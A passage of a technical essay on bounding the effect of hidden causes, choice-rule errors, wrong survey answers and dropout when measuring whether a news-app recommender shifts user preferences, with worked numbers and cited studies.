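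The regression gives a single average effect and assumes that the other variables act linearly. If exposure is yes or no, the result is still a weighted average of effects, but some kinds of user may count for more than others. Freidling and Zhao also warn that the range obtained by inserting estimates into the formula may not be a valid confidence interval, and they recommend resampling here too.

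### Which measure to use

Four numbers now describe how strong a hidden cause would have to be for the 20-point shift in the news app to be zero.

| Measure | What the number limits | Value for the news app |
|---|---|---|
| Λ | A user's odds of exposure, compared with the odds given her recorded data | 1.5 |
| Γ | The odds of exposure of two users with the same recorded data | 2.25 |
| E-value | The hidden cause's links with exposure and with preferences, as ratios | 2.37 |
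| Robustness value | The share of variation in each that the hidden cause explains | 18% |

The numbers come from the same data, so 2.37 isn't stronger evidence than 1.5. An assessor who has individual logs should normally use Λ, because it gives an interval for the shift as well as a tipping value, makes the best use of recorded data, and extends to sequences of exposures. Γ is the natural choice if the study has already matched users in pairs.

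The E-value is useful when a company has published only two percentages. It shows how far a result is from zero, but it can't show whether a shift is below a tolerable limit unless the assessor adapts the formula. The robustness value suits preference scores already analysed by regression, particularly if the hidden cause the assessor has in mind probably has a moderate effect on both exposure and preferences.

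Quick methods have some value because the alternative is often no sensitivity analysis at all. Freidling and Zhao cite Cinelli and Hazlett's finding that only 4 of 64 observational studies in three leading political science journals in 2017 included a formal one.

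## Repeated exposure: hidden causes that vary and hidden causes that persist

All four measures treat a month on a feed as a single exposure, but a recommender picks a new set of items every time a user opens the app, and a companion chatbot writes a new reply to every message. A hidden cause may influence each of these choices only slightly, but its influence adds up if it always pushes in the same direction.

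### A feed that changes nobody

Namkoong and colleagues show how fast this happens with a short example, adapted here to the news app. Suppose half of all users have a fixed inclination towards sensational news and the other half don't. Once a day, the feed shows each user a slate of either all sensational or all local news. The feed tends to follow users' inclinations, so an inclined user gets the sensational slate with probability $\sqrt{\Gamma}/(1+\sqrt{\Gamma})$ and any other user gets it with probability $1/(1+\sqrt{\Gamma})$. For Γ = 1.5, these probabilities are 55% and 45%. The app doesn't record the inclination, and no slate changes what users want.

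After $T$ days, an analyst compares the users who saw only sensational slates with those who saw only local ones. The chance of $T$ sensational slates in a row is $(\sqrt{\Gamma}/(1+\sqrt{\Gamma}))^T$ for an inclined user and $(1/(1+\sqrt{\Gamma}))^T$ for anyone else. The first is $\Gamma^{T/2}$ times the second. Since the two halves of the population are equally large, the share of inclined people among those who saw only sensational slates is $\Gamma^{T/2}/(\Gamma^{T/2}+1)$. Among those who saw only local slates it is $1/(\Gamma^{T/2}+1)$. The feed therefore appears to have shifted preferences by

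$$\frac{\Gamma^{T/2}-1}{\Gamma^{T/2}+1}$$

With Γ = 1.5, $\Gamma^{1/2}$ is 1.22, and the false effect after one day is 0.22 ÷ 2.22, or 10 percentage points. After ten days, $\Gamma^{5}$ is 7.59, and the false effect is 6.59 ÷ 8.59, or 77 points.

Only about 14 in 10,000 users would have a record as extreme as ten sensational slates in a row. But milder comparisons are misleading too. Among users who saw seven sensational slates out of ten, 69% prefer sensational news, compared with 31% of those who saw three.

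The example also shows how misleading a tipping value can be. If we treat the ten days as one exposure and compare the two extreme groups, the 77-point effect has a tipping value of Λ = 7.6. The trait in this example reaches that value by multiplying the odds of exposure by only 1.22 a day (more exactly, the square root of 1.5) for ten days. An assessor would probably mistake the finding for a robust one, since it is hard to think of a trait that multiplies anyone's odds of exposure by 7.6.

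Namkoong and colleagues conclude that if hidden causes can affect every decision, one can almost always question an evaluation based on logs. In this case a survey on the first day would expose the error, because each user's preferences would be the same on the last day as on the first. A survey would help less with a trait that affects how easily people change, since two users can start with the same preferences and differ in that trait.

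### When a hidden cause affects only one decision

Sometimes a hidden cause affects only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues' main example is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a patient arrives, conditions missing from the record may influence whether doctors give antibiotics. Afterwards, doctors follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

In a simulation of up to five decisions per patient, the researchers compared two policies that differed only in whether they always or never gave antibiotics at the start. A simple bound divides every good outcome by Γ and multiplies every bad one by Γ. It doesn't require the weights to average 1, whereas the researchers' method does. When the true strength of the hidden cause was Γ = 5, the conclusion that antibiotics help had a tipping value of 5.6 by their method and 1.75 by the simple bound. An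 analyst who knew the true strength could therefore still have recommended antibiotics, but only by using the researchers' method.

A second simulation, of therapies for children with autism who speak little, had a hidden cause that affected which children clinicians chose to give a speech device at week 12. In one case, the ordinary estimate favoured adding the device for slow responders, although giving it to every child from the start worked better. At Γ = 2, the true strength of the hidden cause, the bounds correctly showed that hidden causes could account for the apparent advantage.

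This model could fit a feed if users chose the new ranking on a sign-up screen for reasons the app didn't record, and software then picked every slate using only logged features. It would not fit if users also decided each evening how long to keep scrolling, and it would rarely fit a chatbot. Namkoong and colleagues note that extending their method to even a handful of decisions affected by hidden causes leads to an optimisation problem their approach cannot handle.

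### Moods and personality traits

If hidden causes can affect every step, it matters how long each one lasts. Bruns-Smith distinguishes hidden causes that take an unrelated value at every step from those that persist. His example of the first is a shock to the oil supply that influences a central bank's decisions, since an earthquake in an oil field this quarter is little help in predicting next quarter's shocks. For the second, he gives a patient's socio-economic status, which hardly changes between hospital visits.

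For the news app, suppose a restless mood makes a user tap a "trending" tab full of sensational stories, and also makes those stories more likely to change her tastes. If tomorrow's mood is unrelated to today's, we can average over moods. With $x$ for her recorded state, $a$ for the slate, $u$ for her mood and $x'$ for her state the next day, the chance of moving from $x$ to $x'$ is

$$P(x' \mid x, a) = \sum_u p(u)\,P(x' \mid x, u, a)$$

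This chance is the same every day, whatever happened before. The recorded states therefore form a Markov process, meaning that once the present state is known, earlier states don't help predict the next one. Estimating the chance from the log still gives the wrong value, because restless days are over-represented among the days with sensational slates, but the analyst knows there is only one number to bound.

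With a persistent trait, there is no such number. Suppose half of all users are susceptible, and each sensational slate gives a susceptible user a 20% chance of a lasting switch to preferring sensational news. Nobody else switches, and local slates have no effect. The log comes from a feed that chose each slate by coin toss, so the trait did not affect exposure and is not a hidden cause in the sense used so far.

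On the first day, 10% of the users who see a sensational slate switch. By the tenth day, many susceptible users have already switched, and the rate among the remaining users who see one is only 5.6%. A model that treats the recorded state as a full description of a user averages the daily rates over the ten days to get 7.9%, and so predicts that ten sensational slates in a row would switch 56% of users. The true figure is 45%, because only half of users can switch and 89% of them would.

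Bruns-Smith notes that when hidden states persist, many methods are biased even if the data come from a randomised trial. He gives one exception, reweighting whole histories instead of chaining single steps together. In the example, that means looking at the users who happened to see ten sensational slates in a row, 45% of whom will have switched. But only one user in 1,024 has such a history, and Namkoong and colleagues found that this kind of estimate became difficult beyond about ten steps.

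When slates are chosen at random, a model that takes a user's whole history as input, like Carroll and colleagues' network, could in principle learn that people who resist several sensational slates are probably not susceptible. But its predictions would be wrong if susceptibility also influenced which slates people saw.

### Finding the worst case one step at a time

Multiplying the limits for one exposure is an obvious way to bound the effect of many, but the resulting bounds can be too wide to be of much use. If each feed is equally likely at each step and Λ is 1.5, the weight on a user's outcome lies between 0.83 and 1.25 after one step, as before. After ten steps, it lies between 0.16 and 9.3. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, call such bounds "exponentially conservative".

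If the hidden cause takes a fresh value at each step, a much better method is available. Let $V_k(x)$ be the lowest possible chance that a user now in state $x$ will prefer sensational news $k$ steps later, on the feed that we are assessing. With no steps left, $V_0$ is 1 if she prefers it now and 0 if she doesn't. For longer periods we work backwards:

$$V_k(x) = \min_{P}\ \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x)\, V_{k-1}(x')$$

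Robust value iteration takes the minimum over all transition probabilities consistent with the log and with the limit on the hidden cause. Bruns-Smith solves a small optimisation problem for each state at each step, so the computation grows only linearly with the number of steps.

The analyst can validly work state by state only if the worst case for one state doesn't rule out the worst case for another. A set of dynamics models with this property is called rectangular. Without rectangularity, the analyst must find the worst combination across all states at once. Kallus and Zhou point out that this is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a fast exact method for large cases.

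Rectangularity can fail mildly even within one state. If a mood makes sensational slates more likely, it must make some other slates less likely, so the worst cases for different slates may conflict. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, note that with two possible actions and a limit like Tan's, the analyst can treat each combination of state and action separately. With more actions, Bruns-Smith solves for all the actions in a state together, which is slower but still manageable.

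Bruns-Smith and Zhou also adapt the method to data with too many recorded features for a table of states, replacing the table with a regression that they refit at each step. They tried this version in simulations and on hospital records of sepsis patients.

The bounds differ greatly depending on whether hidden causes are redrawn or persist. Bruns-Smith calculated the lowest possible value of a new policy in four standard test problems, using both his own method, which assumes a fresh cause at each step, and that of Namkoong and colleagues, which allows the cause to persist. Values are total rewards, so higher is better.

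| Test problem | Old policy | New policy if nothing is hidden | Lowest value with a redrawn cause | Lowest value if the cause may persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 0.340 | 0.519 | 0.254 | 0.044 |
| Graph | −0.179 | 0.701 | 0.399 | 0.028 |
| Discrete MC | −18.19 | −15.69 | −15.96 | −64.50 |
| Gridworld | −0.499 | −0.359 | −0.411 | −2.391 |

In three of the four problems, the bound for redrawn causes is above the value of the old policy, so the analyst can conclude that the new policy is better. If the cause may persist, the analyst can conclude this only for the graph problem. Even this understates the difficulty, because the hidden cause affected only the first step in these tests. The two methods also measure the cause's strength differently, one by Λ and the other by Γ. When Bruns-Smith set Λ and Γ to the same number, which favours the method of Namkoong and colleagues, that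 method's bounds improved on the first two problems but remained unusable on the other two.

Analysts can tighten the bounds by also limiting how strongly the hidden cause affects outcomes, as the E-value does for a single exposure. Bruns-Smith adds a parameter Δ, which limits how far the hidden cause may multiply or divide the odds of moving to each next state. With Δ = 2 in the gridworld, the new policy's lowest value stayed above the old policy's at every Λ he tried, up to 10. Without a limit on transitions, a simpler version of the method lost this guarantee at a Λ below 3. Someone who understands the mechanism has to choose Δ, since it can't be determined from the log.

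His bounds nevertheless widened as the number of steps grew. To check whether this was an artefact, he took the worst-case model the method had found and calculated the policy's value in it. On three of the problems, this value matched the bound almost exactly, so the bounds widened there because a hidden cause that acts many times is harder to rule out.

### A lasting switch in preferences

The switch in the susceptibility example can serve as a simple model of preference change in general. In another invented case, each user on the new ranking has a 10% chance at each step of switching permanently to preferring sensational news. On the random feed, the chance is 2%, which we treat as natural drift. All users start without the preference, users on the same feed are equally likely to switch, and the app observes every switch. After ten steps, $1 - 0.9^{10}$ = 65% of users on the ranking have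 switched, compared with $1 - 0.98^{10}$ = 18% on the random feed, an excess of 47 percentage points.

We can allow for errors in these two rates with a rule from *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2024), which lets each transition probability be up to Λ times higher or lower than in the log. For Λ = 1.5, the ranking's rate is between 6.7% and 15%, and the drift is between 1.3% and 3%.

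Under this rule, the minimisation at each step has a simple solution. If $V$ is the value of the next state, its lowest possible expected value is

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[V] + \left(1-\frac{1}{\Lambda}\right)\mathrm{CVaR}[V]$$

Both terms use the recorded transition probabilities. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average of $V$ over the worst $1/(\Lambda+1)$ of outcomes, or 40% when Λ is 1.5. With one step to go, 10% of the ranking's users switch, so the average of $V$ is 0.10. The worst 40% of outcomes contain no switches, so their average is zero and the formula gives 0.10 ÷ 1.5 = 6.7%. The lowest chance is 12.9% two steps from the end and 50% ten steps from the end.

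At most 26% could have switched on the random feed, so the smallest excess is 24 points. The largest is 68 points, if 80% would switch on the ranking and 13% on the random feed. This interval bounds the two rates separately, so it allows for the log overstating one and understating the other. Other assumptions give narrower intervals from the same data.

| Assumption, with Λ = 1.5 | Switched on the ranking | Switched on the random feed | Excess in points |
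|---|---|---|---|
| Both recorded rates are correct | 65% | 18% | 47 |
| Each rate may be wrong by the factor Λ, separately | 50% to 80% | 13% to 26% | 24 to 68 |
| Both are wrong by the same factor, in the same direction | 50% to 80% | 13% to 26% | 37 to 54 |
| A lottery has established the drift rate | 50% to 80% | 18% | 32 to 62 |
| Λ limits the odds of exposure, and each feed is equally common | 58% to 74% | 15% to 22% | 36 to 58 |

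The two errors can go in opposite directions even when the same hidden cause makes people switch more easily on both feeds. If restless people switch easily and also tend to choose the ranking, the logged switching rate will be too high for the ranking and too low for the random feed. An assessor would need a reason to rule this out before using the third row. Assigning a small group to the random feed by lottery is a more reliable way to narrow the interval.

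The last row uses Tan's limit on the odds of exposure, which keeps the factor on each rate between 0.83 and 1.25 when the feeds are equally common. The same Λ is therefore a looser limit under the rule of Bennett and colleagues, and anyone who reports Λ = 1.5 has to specify which quantity it limits. The two limits are nearly the same for a kind of slate that the old system almost never showed.

If we also use Bruns-Smith's Δ to assume that the hidden cause changes the odds of a switch by at most a factor of two, the range for the ranking narrows from 58–74% to 62–69%.

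The conclusion that the ranking causes some excess switching holds until the lowest rate on the ranking meets the highest drift rate, when 0.10/Λ = 0.02Λ. The tipping value is therefore the square root of 5, or about 2.24, however many steps there are. By contrast, the feed in the first example could create a false effect of any size given enough days. The results differ because here we have assumed that the hidden cause takes a fresh value each time. The tipping value for a claim about the size of the excess does depend on the number of steps. For the claim that the excess is more than 25 points after ten steps, it is about 1.46.

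Bennett and colleagues also show how to estimate such bounds when there are too many states to list. Their method combines estimates of the worst-case values, the cut-off for the worst outcomes, and how often users would reach each state in the worst case. Small errors in these estimates largely cancel, and the method's confidence interval accounts for both sampling error and Λ. If one of the estimates is badly wrong, the bounds are in some cases still valid but wider than necessary. In a synthetic test with 20,000 recorded transitions, the method was more accurate on average than either of two simpler ones at each value of Λ tested, from 1 to 8.

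Their factor allows for hidden causes and also for users who will respond differently next year than they did in the logs, for example because an election has made them more interested in politics. Even a company that keeps its old recommender would then be unsure of its effect, because the same feed could lead these users into states that the logs seldom contain.

### Long-run averages

Kallus and Zhou were earlier in deriving sharp bounds for a hidden cause that acts at every step, but they bound a different quantity, the average over an unlimited period. Let $w(k)$ be how many times more often users would be in state $k$ under the new policy than they are in the logs. If the analyst knew the chance $\pi_u$ that the old system chose each slate, given the user's state and the hidden cause, these ratios would have to satisfy

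$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi_u}\,w(s) \;\middle|\; \text{next state is } k\right] = w(k)$$

where $s$ is the state before the move and $\pi'$ is the new policy. The equation says that the flow of users into each state must match the number the new policy keeps there. Since $\pi_u$ is unknown, many sets of ratios may satisfy the equation for some $\pi_u$ within the limit Λ. The bounds are the lowest and highest long-run averages that these sets imply.

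Checking one set of ratios is easy, but finding the extreme sets is hard, so Kallus and Zhou use an approximate search. This search can stop short of the true extremes, making the reported interval too narrow. In one of their tests, a random walk between two states, the true value was within the bounds when the limit matched the strength of the hidden cause they had programmed.

These bounds suit preferences that come and go. They don't help with the lasting switch, because everyone would eventually switch under either feed, making the long-run difference zero. Assessors usually want to know what happens over a month or a year, and value iteration is better for that.

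Kallus and Zhou assume that $w$ doesn't depend on the hidden cause, and say that this holds whether the cause is a fixed trait or is redrawn each time. The claim about fixed traits seems too broad. Suppose susceptible users prefer sensational news 80% of the time the day after a sensational slate and 20% of the time after a local one, while other users prefer it 20% of the time after either. Susceptible users then prefer it 50% of the time on a feed that alternates at random and 80% of the time on an all-sensational feed. Their ratio is 1.6, while other users' ratio is 1, so $w$ depends on the trait. Both Bruns-Smith and Bennett et al. read the assumption as covering only redrawn causes, and assessors should do the same.

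### Causes that persist

Many hidden causes that matter for preferences persist. An appetite for conflict may last for decades, and loneliness after a move may last for months. Value iteration can fail for such causes even when its sensitivity parameter is set correctly. In the susceptibility example, the feed chose slates at random, so the correct limit on the odds of exposure is Λ = 1. With that limit, the method returns a single value, 56%, but the true value is 45%. The interval includes 45% only if Bennett and colleagues' factor on transitions is at least about 1.4.

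When a hidden cause stays the same throughout each person's history, one approach is to sort users into types. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) groups histories that appear to follow the same dynamics, then evaluates the new policy within each group, where the hidden cause no longer varies. In a sepsis simulator, this method did much better than methods that ignored the hidden cause.

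Whether this would work for a feed depends on how much history the app has for each user. In the first example, where inclined users get sensational slates 55% of the time and others 45%, an analyst who looked only at the slates would need about 260 per user to classify 95% of people correctly. A busy app might collect that many in a month, but ten would be far too few. The approach also assumes that users fall into a few distinct types, but their susceptibility probably varies by degrees.

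Other researchers use proxies, which are recorded variables that reflect the hidden cause, such as a user's behaviour before the study began. Bruns-Smith and Zhou caution that these methods need further, unverifiable assumptions about how well the proxies capture the hidden cause, and that estimation is statistically difficult. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists proxies alongside instruments and sensitivity analysis as options when the necessary variables are missing, but its sharp sequential bounds still assume a hidden cause without memory.

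An assessor who suspects a persistent trait can also treat the whole month as one exposure again. This requires no assumption about how the hidden cause changes from day to day, but the limit then has to cover the trait's accumulated influence. In the original news app, a Λ of 1.22 for the whole month gives a shift of between 11 and 27 points. If 1.22 is instead the limit for each of ten days, the limit for the whole period could be as high as 7.6, and the interval runs from −32 to 55 points. The interval with no limit on the hidden cause was −40 to 60.

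## Errors in measuring preferences: choice rules, survey answers and missing users

A lottery that assigned the news app's feeds would deal with hidden causes, fleeting or persistent. Researchers would still have to infer what users want at the end of the month from their clicks, or ask them. But clicks can change when preferences don't, people give wrong answers, and some users leave before anyone can ask. To isolate these errors, suppose again that a lottery assigned the feeds.

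### When users click more consistently

In the logit rule, a user's preference is always multiplied by β, the number that measures how consistently she follows her preferences. Suppose half of every slate is sensational news and half is local news. Let $v$ be how much more she values a sensational story than a local one. The odds that she picks a sensational story are then $e^{\beta v}$, so

$$\beta v = \ln\frac{\text{share of her clicks on sensational stories}}{\text{share of her clicks on local stories}}$$

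A user's clicks determine the product of β and $v$ but neither number separately. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) states that, in logit models generally, choices determine the value of an option only up to scale. Analysts usually fix the amount of randomness in the choices and measure everything else relative to it.

In a hypothetical case, the share of a user's clicks that go to sensational stories rises from 60% to 75% during the month. The log odds rise from 0.41 to 1.10. If β is 1 throughout, her preference has risen by 0.69. But she may also have learned to find what she likes more reliably. If β rose to 1.5, her preference at the end is 1.10 ÷ 1.5 = 0.73 and has risen by only 0.33.

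| β at the end, if it was 1 at the start | Preference at the start | Preference at the end | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.65 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 2.71 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |

An assessor who allows β to have grown by up to half should therefore report a shift of 0.33 to 0.69. If β may also have fallen by up to a third, the upper end rises to 1.24. The tipping value, the growth factor in β at which the estimated shift is zero, is about 2.7, the ratio of the two logarithms.

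A rise from 50% to 65% in one person's choices has no tipping value, because β can only amplify a taste the person already has. The same rule doesn't hold for a group's average. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer sensational stories ($v$ = 1) and 40% strongly dislike them ($v$ = −3). If β rises from 0.5 to 2, the group's share of clicks on sensational stories rises from 45% to 53%, although nobody's preference has changed. An assessor should therefore apply the rule to individual users, or at least to groups of users with similar tastes.

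The ranking could change β. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that logit and similar rules attribute all differences in how often people choose an option to differences in value, but people also choose erratically when options are hard to compare. A ranking that puts clearly different headlines side by side could therefore make clicks more consistent without changing users' preferences.

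Researchers can sometimes tell from the logs that a single β is wrong. If a user picks story A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the odds multiply under the logit rule (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so she should pick A over C 69% of the time. Averages over many users can break this pattern even if each user follows the rule, and *Is Complexity the Problem?* develops tests that allow for differences between people. Even if the choices on each feed pass such a test, β could still differ between the feeds.

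Carroll and colleagues' model still estimated preferences well, especially initial ones, when they gave it a moderately wrong choice rule for the simulated users. The rule was still a logit, and the only error was in how β varied around the circle of preferences. Their comparison of recommenders with and without a penalty used the correct β throughout, so their results don't show how much a wrong β would change $D$. The error could matter, because a recommender that drives these users to 270° also makes them click more consistently.

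Preferences in that simulation also all have the same strength, since each is a point on a circle and only its direction varies. This probably helps explain why the wrong β made click predictions worse. In an app where tastes can be strong or weak, doubling β and halving every preference would leave every predicted click unchanged, so the predictions would not reveal the error.

One remedy is to measure a preference against something whose value to the user is unlikely to have changed. *logitr* (2022), which describes software for fitting logit models, warns that coefficients from different data sets are not directly comparable because β may differ, whereas estimates of what people would pay are comparable because β cancels out. A free news app has no prices, but it may have advertisements. Suppose each second of advertising before a story lowers its value to the user by 0.1, in the same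 units as $v$, and at first she would sit through about 4 seconds to get a sensational story instead of a local one. If only β has grown, the estimated effects of advertising and sensationalism grow in proportion, and she would still accept 4 seconds. If β is the same and her taste for sensational stories has grown, she would accept 11. This works only if the ranking hasn't changed how much she minds advertisements.

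With such a reference point, an analyst can estimate β instead of assuming it. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) compared the two approaches on randomly generated choices. When the analysis estimated the noise together with the preferences, the errors shrank towards zero as the number of choices grew to 5,000. When it fixed the noise at a wrong value, the errors depended heavily on that value.

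An assessor can also drop the choice rule and report only behaviour, for example by showing both groups the same test slate and comparing their clicks. Carroll and colleagues mention this option but note that it does not recover the preferences behind the choices. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) shows why that matters. Kalra replaced the personalised feed of a TikTok-like Indian platform with random posts for 2 million users, while 6 million kept the algorithm. Over a month, users with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts but became 18% more likely to share each one they saw. If sharing measured preference, the random feed would have given people a stronger taste for toxic posts. But political attitudes in later surveys did not differ between the groups, and Kalra says the survey could rule out changes as small as 5 percentage points. She concludes that tastes stayed largely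 fixed and that people sought out posts the feed no longer supplied.

### Wrong answers

Surveys don't need a choice rule, but some people misread the question, answer carelessly or are too embarrassed to answer truthfully. Suppose 10% of users in both groups give the opposite of their true answer. If the true share who prefer sensational news is $p$, the survey will show $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$. The measured gap between the groups is then 80% of the true gap. A true gap of 25 points, between 62.5% and 37.5%, would appear as the app's 20-point gap, between 60% and 40%.

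Errors that differ between the groups can make preferences appear to have shifted when they haven't. Errors that are equally common in both groups can't do this, though they can hide part of a real shift. Suppose the ranking has no effect and half of each group prefers sensational news. On the ranking, 20% of those who don't prefer it say they do, perhaps because they report what they have been reading. On the random feed, 20% of those who do prefer it say they don't, perhaps because they haven't seen much of it lately. The survey would again show 60% and 40%.

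To calculate bounds, let $q$ be the share in a group who say they prefer sensational news. Let $f$ be the share of people without the preference who claim it, and $g$ the share of people with the preference who deny it. The true share is

$$p = \frac{q-f}{1-f-g}$$

If $f$ and $g$ are each at most 10%, the true share is between 56% and 67% on the ranking and between 33% and 44% on the random feed.

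| Assumption about wrong answers | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| There are none | 20 |
| $f$ and $g$ are 10% in both groups | 25 |
| $f$ and $g$ are at most 10% and the same in both groups | 20 to 25 |
| $f$ and $g$ are at most 10% and may differ between groups | 11 to 33 |
| $f$ and $g$ are at most 20% and may differ between groups | 0 to 50 |

The tipping value is therefore an error rate of 20%. If an assessor can show that the groups have the same error rates, the true gap is at least as large as the observed one, provided that $f$ and $g$ add up to less than 100%.

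People might also tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether a chatbot could talk people out of conspiracy theories. They cite earlier work that found such answers are not a meaningful problem in anonymous online experiments, and they think it implausible that, one or two months later, participants would still remember what the researchers expected. These arguments are less reassuring when a company surveys customers under their account names, or when the chatbot itself conducts the survey.

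Researchers can roughly estimate the error rate by asking a random sample of each group the same question again a day later. If preferences are stable over one day and 10% of answers are wrong each time, independently, then 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of people will give two different answers. If answers change more often on one feed, the error rates probably differ. This check misses people who deny the same taste both times. To catch them, the app could let users choose which feed to keep, and researchers could compare those choices with the survey answers.

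Errors in a survey taken before the month began are less of a problem. With a lottery, they are equally common in both groups on average. Without one, the assessor relies on initial preferences to make the groups comparable, and the tipping value of Λ = 3 calculated earlier assumed that everyone had reported theirs correctly. *Partial Identification with Noisy Covariates* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to relax this assumption. The analyst uses expert judgment or other data to limit how far the recorded distribution of initial preferences in each group can be from the true one. For a yes-or-no question, the limit is the largest possible gap between the recorded and true shares. An algorithm then searches all the distributions within the limit for those that give the lowest and highest effects. The method is for errors in the variables that an analyst adjusts for, so it would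 not correct errors in the survey at the end of the month.

### Users who leave or do not answer

In Kalra's experiment, 3.0% of the users who kept the algorithm left the platform during the month, and the random feed raised this rate by 0.6 percentage points. Kalra notes that users with a stronger taste for toxic content were more likely to leave when they got the random feed. A survey of only the remaining users may therefore miss those whose preferences matter most to the assessor.

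The usual method for bounding the effect of such losses comes from *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2009), which studied Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. A lottery decided who could enrol, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme affected who had a job. The same problem arises when a feed affects who answers a survey.

Suppose 90% of the news app's exposed users answer the final survey and 80% of the others do, and that 60% and 40% of those who answer say they prefer sensational news. Lee's method assumes monotonicity, which here means that everyone who would answer on the random feed would also answer on the ranking. The 4,500 exposed users who answer then consist of 4,000 who would have answered on either feed and 500 who answer only because they got the ranking. We can't tell which 500 these are, so we consider the two extremes:

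- If all 500 prefer sensational news, we remove them from the 2,700 exposed users who said so. That leaves 2,200 out of 4,000, or 55%, and the shift is 15 points.
- If none of them prefers it, all 2,700 remain out of 4,000, or 67.5%, and the shift is 27.5 points.

The interval is therefore 15 to 27.5 points. If $r_1$ is the higher response rate and $r_0$ the lower, the interval's width for a yes-or-no answer is at most $(r_1 - r_0)/r_0$, which is 12.5 points here. The width depends on the difference between the response rates, not on how many people are missing. In Kalra's experiment, the loss of users alone would give a width of only about 0.6 points, and she reports that her bounds are tight. But she surveyed users by telephone, and the groups could differ more in how many people answered the phone than in how many left.

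The 15 to 27.5 points apply only to people who would answer on either feed, who are 80% of users in this example. To get an interval for all users, the assessor can use Manski's method and fill in the missing answers with their extreme values. Between 54% and 64% of exposed users would then prefer sensational news, compared with between 32% and 52% of the others. This puts the shift between 2 and 32 points and requires no assumption about why people didn't answer.

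This works well for the app because most people answered and the answer is yes or no. The same approach worked badly for Job Corps, where it put the effect on wages between −75% and 80%. With narrower bounds, Lee could reject effects below −3.7% and above 11.2% four years after the lottery. At week 90, his estimated interval was 4.2% to 4.3%, although about 54% of wages were missing.

Monotonicity is doubtful for feeds, since a ranking can drive some people away and a random feed can bore others. Suppose 5% of users would answer only on the random feed. To match the response rates, 15% must then answer only on the ranking and 75% on either. We must then remove people from both groups, which widens the interval for those who would answer on either feed to between 9 and 36 points. At most 10% of users can answer only on the random feed, because only 10% of the exposed users are missing. At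 that extreme the interval is 3 to 46 points, so the shift is positive however badly monotonicity fails.

Equal response rates don't guarantee an accurate estimate either. If 85% of both groups answered, Lee's method would remove nobody and return exactly 20 points. But if one tenth of users would answer only when shown the ranking, and a different tenth only when shown the random feed, the interval would again be 9 to 36 points.

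Costello and colleagues reported Lee's bounds for their chatbot's effect, although they measured beliefs, not preferences. Their participants believed conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some talked with the chatbot about their theory. Others discussed whether cats or dogs make better companions, or read a list of facts about the event. The table shows how much less the first group believed their theories afterwards, on a scale of 0 to 100.

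| Event and comparison | Share who finished (chatbot, comparison) | Simple difference | Lee's interval | Allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, cats or dogs | 89.8%, 97.7% | −9.1 | −12.0 to −7.5 | −16.6 to −2.8 |
| Trump, list of facts | 89.8%, 100% | −4.6 | −9.0 to −1.8 | −13.9 to 3.5 |
| Kirk, cats or dogs | 97.2%, 96.5% | −8.0 | −8.2 to −7.4 | −11.7 to −3.8 |
| Kirk, list of facts | 97.2%, 99.6% | −6.2 | −7.6 to −5.6 | −10.9 to −2.3 |

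In their main analysis, Costello and colleagues gave people who quit the same rating as before the conversation, which assumes that the chatbot had no effect on them. Lee's bounds don't require that assumption, and under them the chatbot still reduced belief in all four comparisons, though sampling error makes the second one uncertain. The chatbot lost more people than the chat about pets in the first experiment and slightly fewer in the second. The second gap is small enough to be due to chance, in which case the analysts may have removed people from the wrong group. They removed only 0.7%, so that mistake would matter little unless the two conversations led different kinds of people to quit.

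Bounds are less informative when more of a group has to be removed to calculate them. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, the bounds required removing 24% of the control group for one task and 29% for another. The effect was between −7.0 and −3.3 on the first task and between −1.6 and 1.9 on the second, where the paper warns that monotonicity is less clear-cut. *Good Question!* (2026), an experiment on giving positive feedback to people who post questions online, lost about a third of its observations, mostly because questions were deleted. But the loss was similar in the control group and among questions that got one upvote, and the bounds on the effect of one upvote stayed above zero.

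Many studies only test whether the groups lost people at different rates. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a study of warnings about AI persuasion, reports that 7.9% of one control group and 11.6% of a group with a specific warning dropped out. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064), and leaving that group out of the combined analysis barely changed the result. These checks are useful, but a non-significant difference can still matter. For a yes-or-no outcome, these dropout rates would make Lee's interval about 4 points wide, which is large relative to a 5-point effect but negligible relative to a 40-point one.

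If the app runs its lottery separately within blocks of similar users, the usual standard errors for Lee's bounds can be larger than necessary. *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (2026) corrects them. The best remedy for missing data is to lose fewer users. Lee notes that more intensive data collection can solve non-response, and an app could pay a random sample of non-respondents to answer.

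An assessor needs long follow-ups to tell a lasting shift from a brief one, but they give people more chances to drop out. About a month after the Kirk experiment, 85.7% of the chatbot group returned for another survey, compared with 81.6% of the other participants. Among those who returned, the chatbot group scored 3.3 points lower on belief in other conspiracy theories (p = 0.044). When Costello and colleagues gave more weight to returning participants who resembled those who dropped out, the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant. They add that such weighting can't correct for differences nobody measured.

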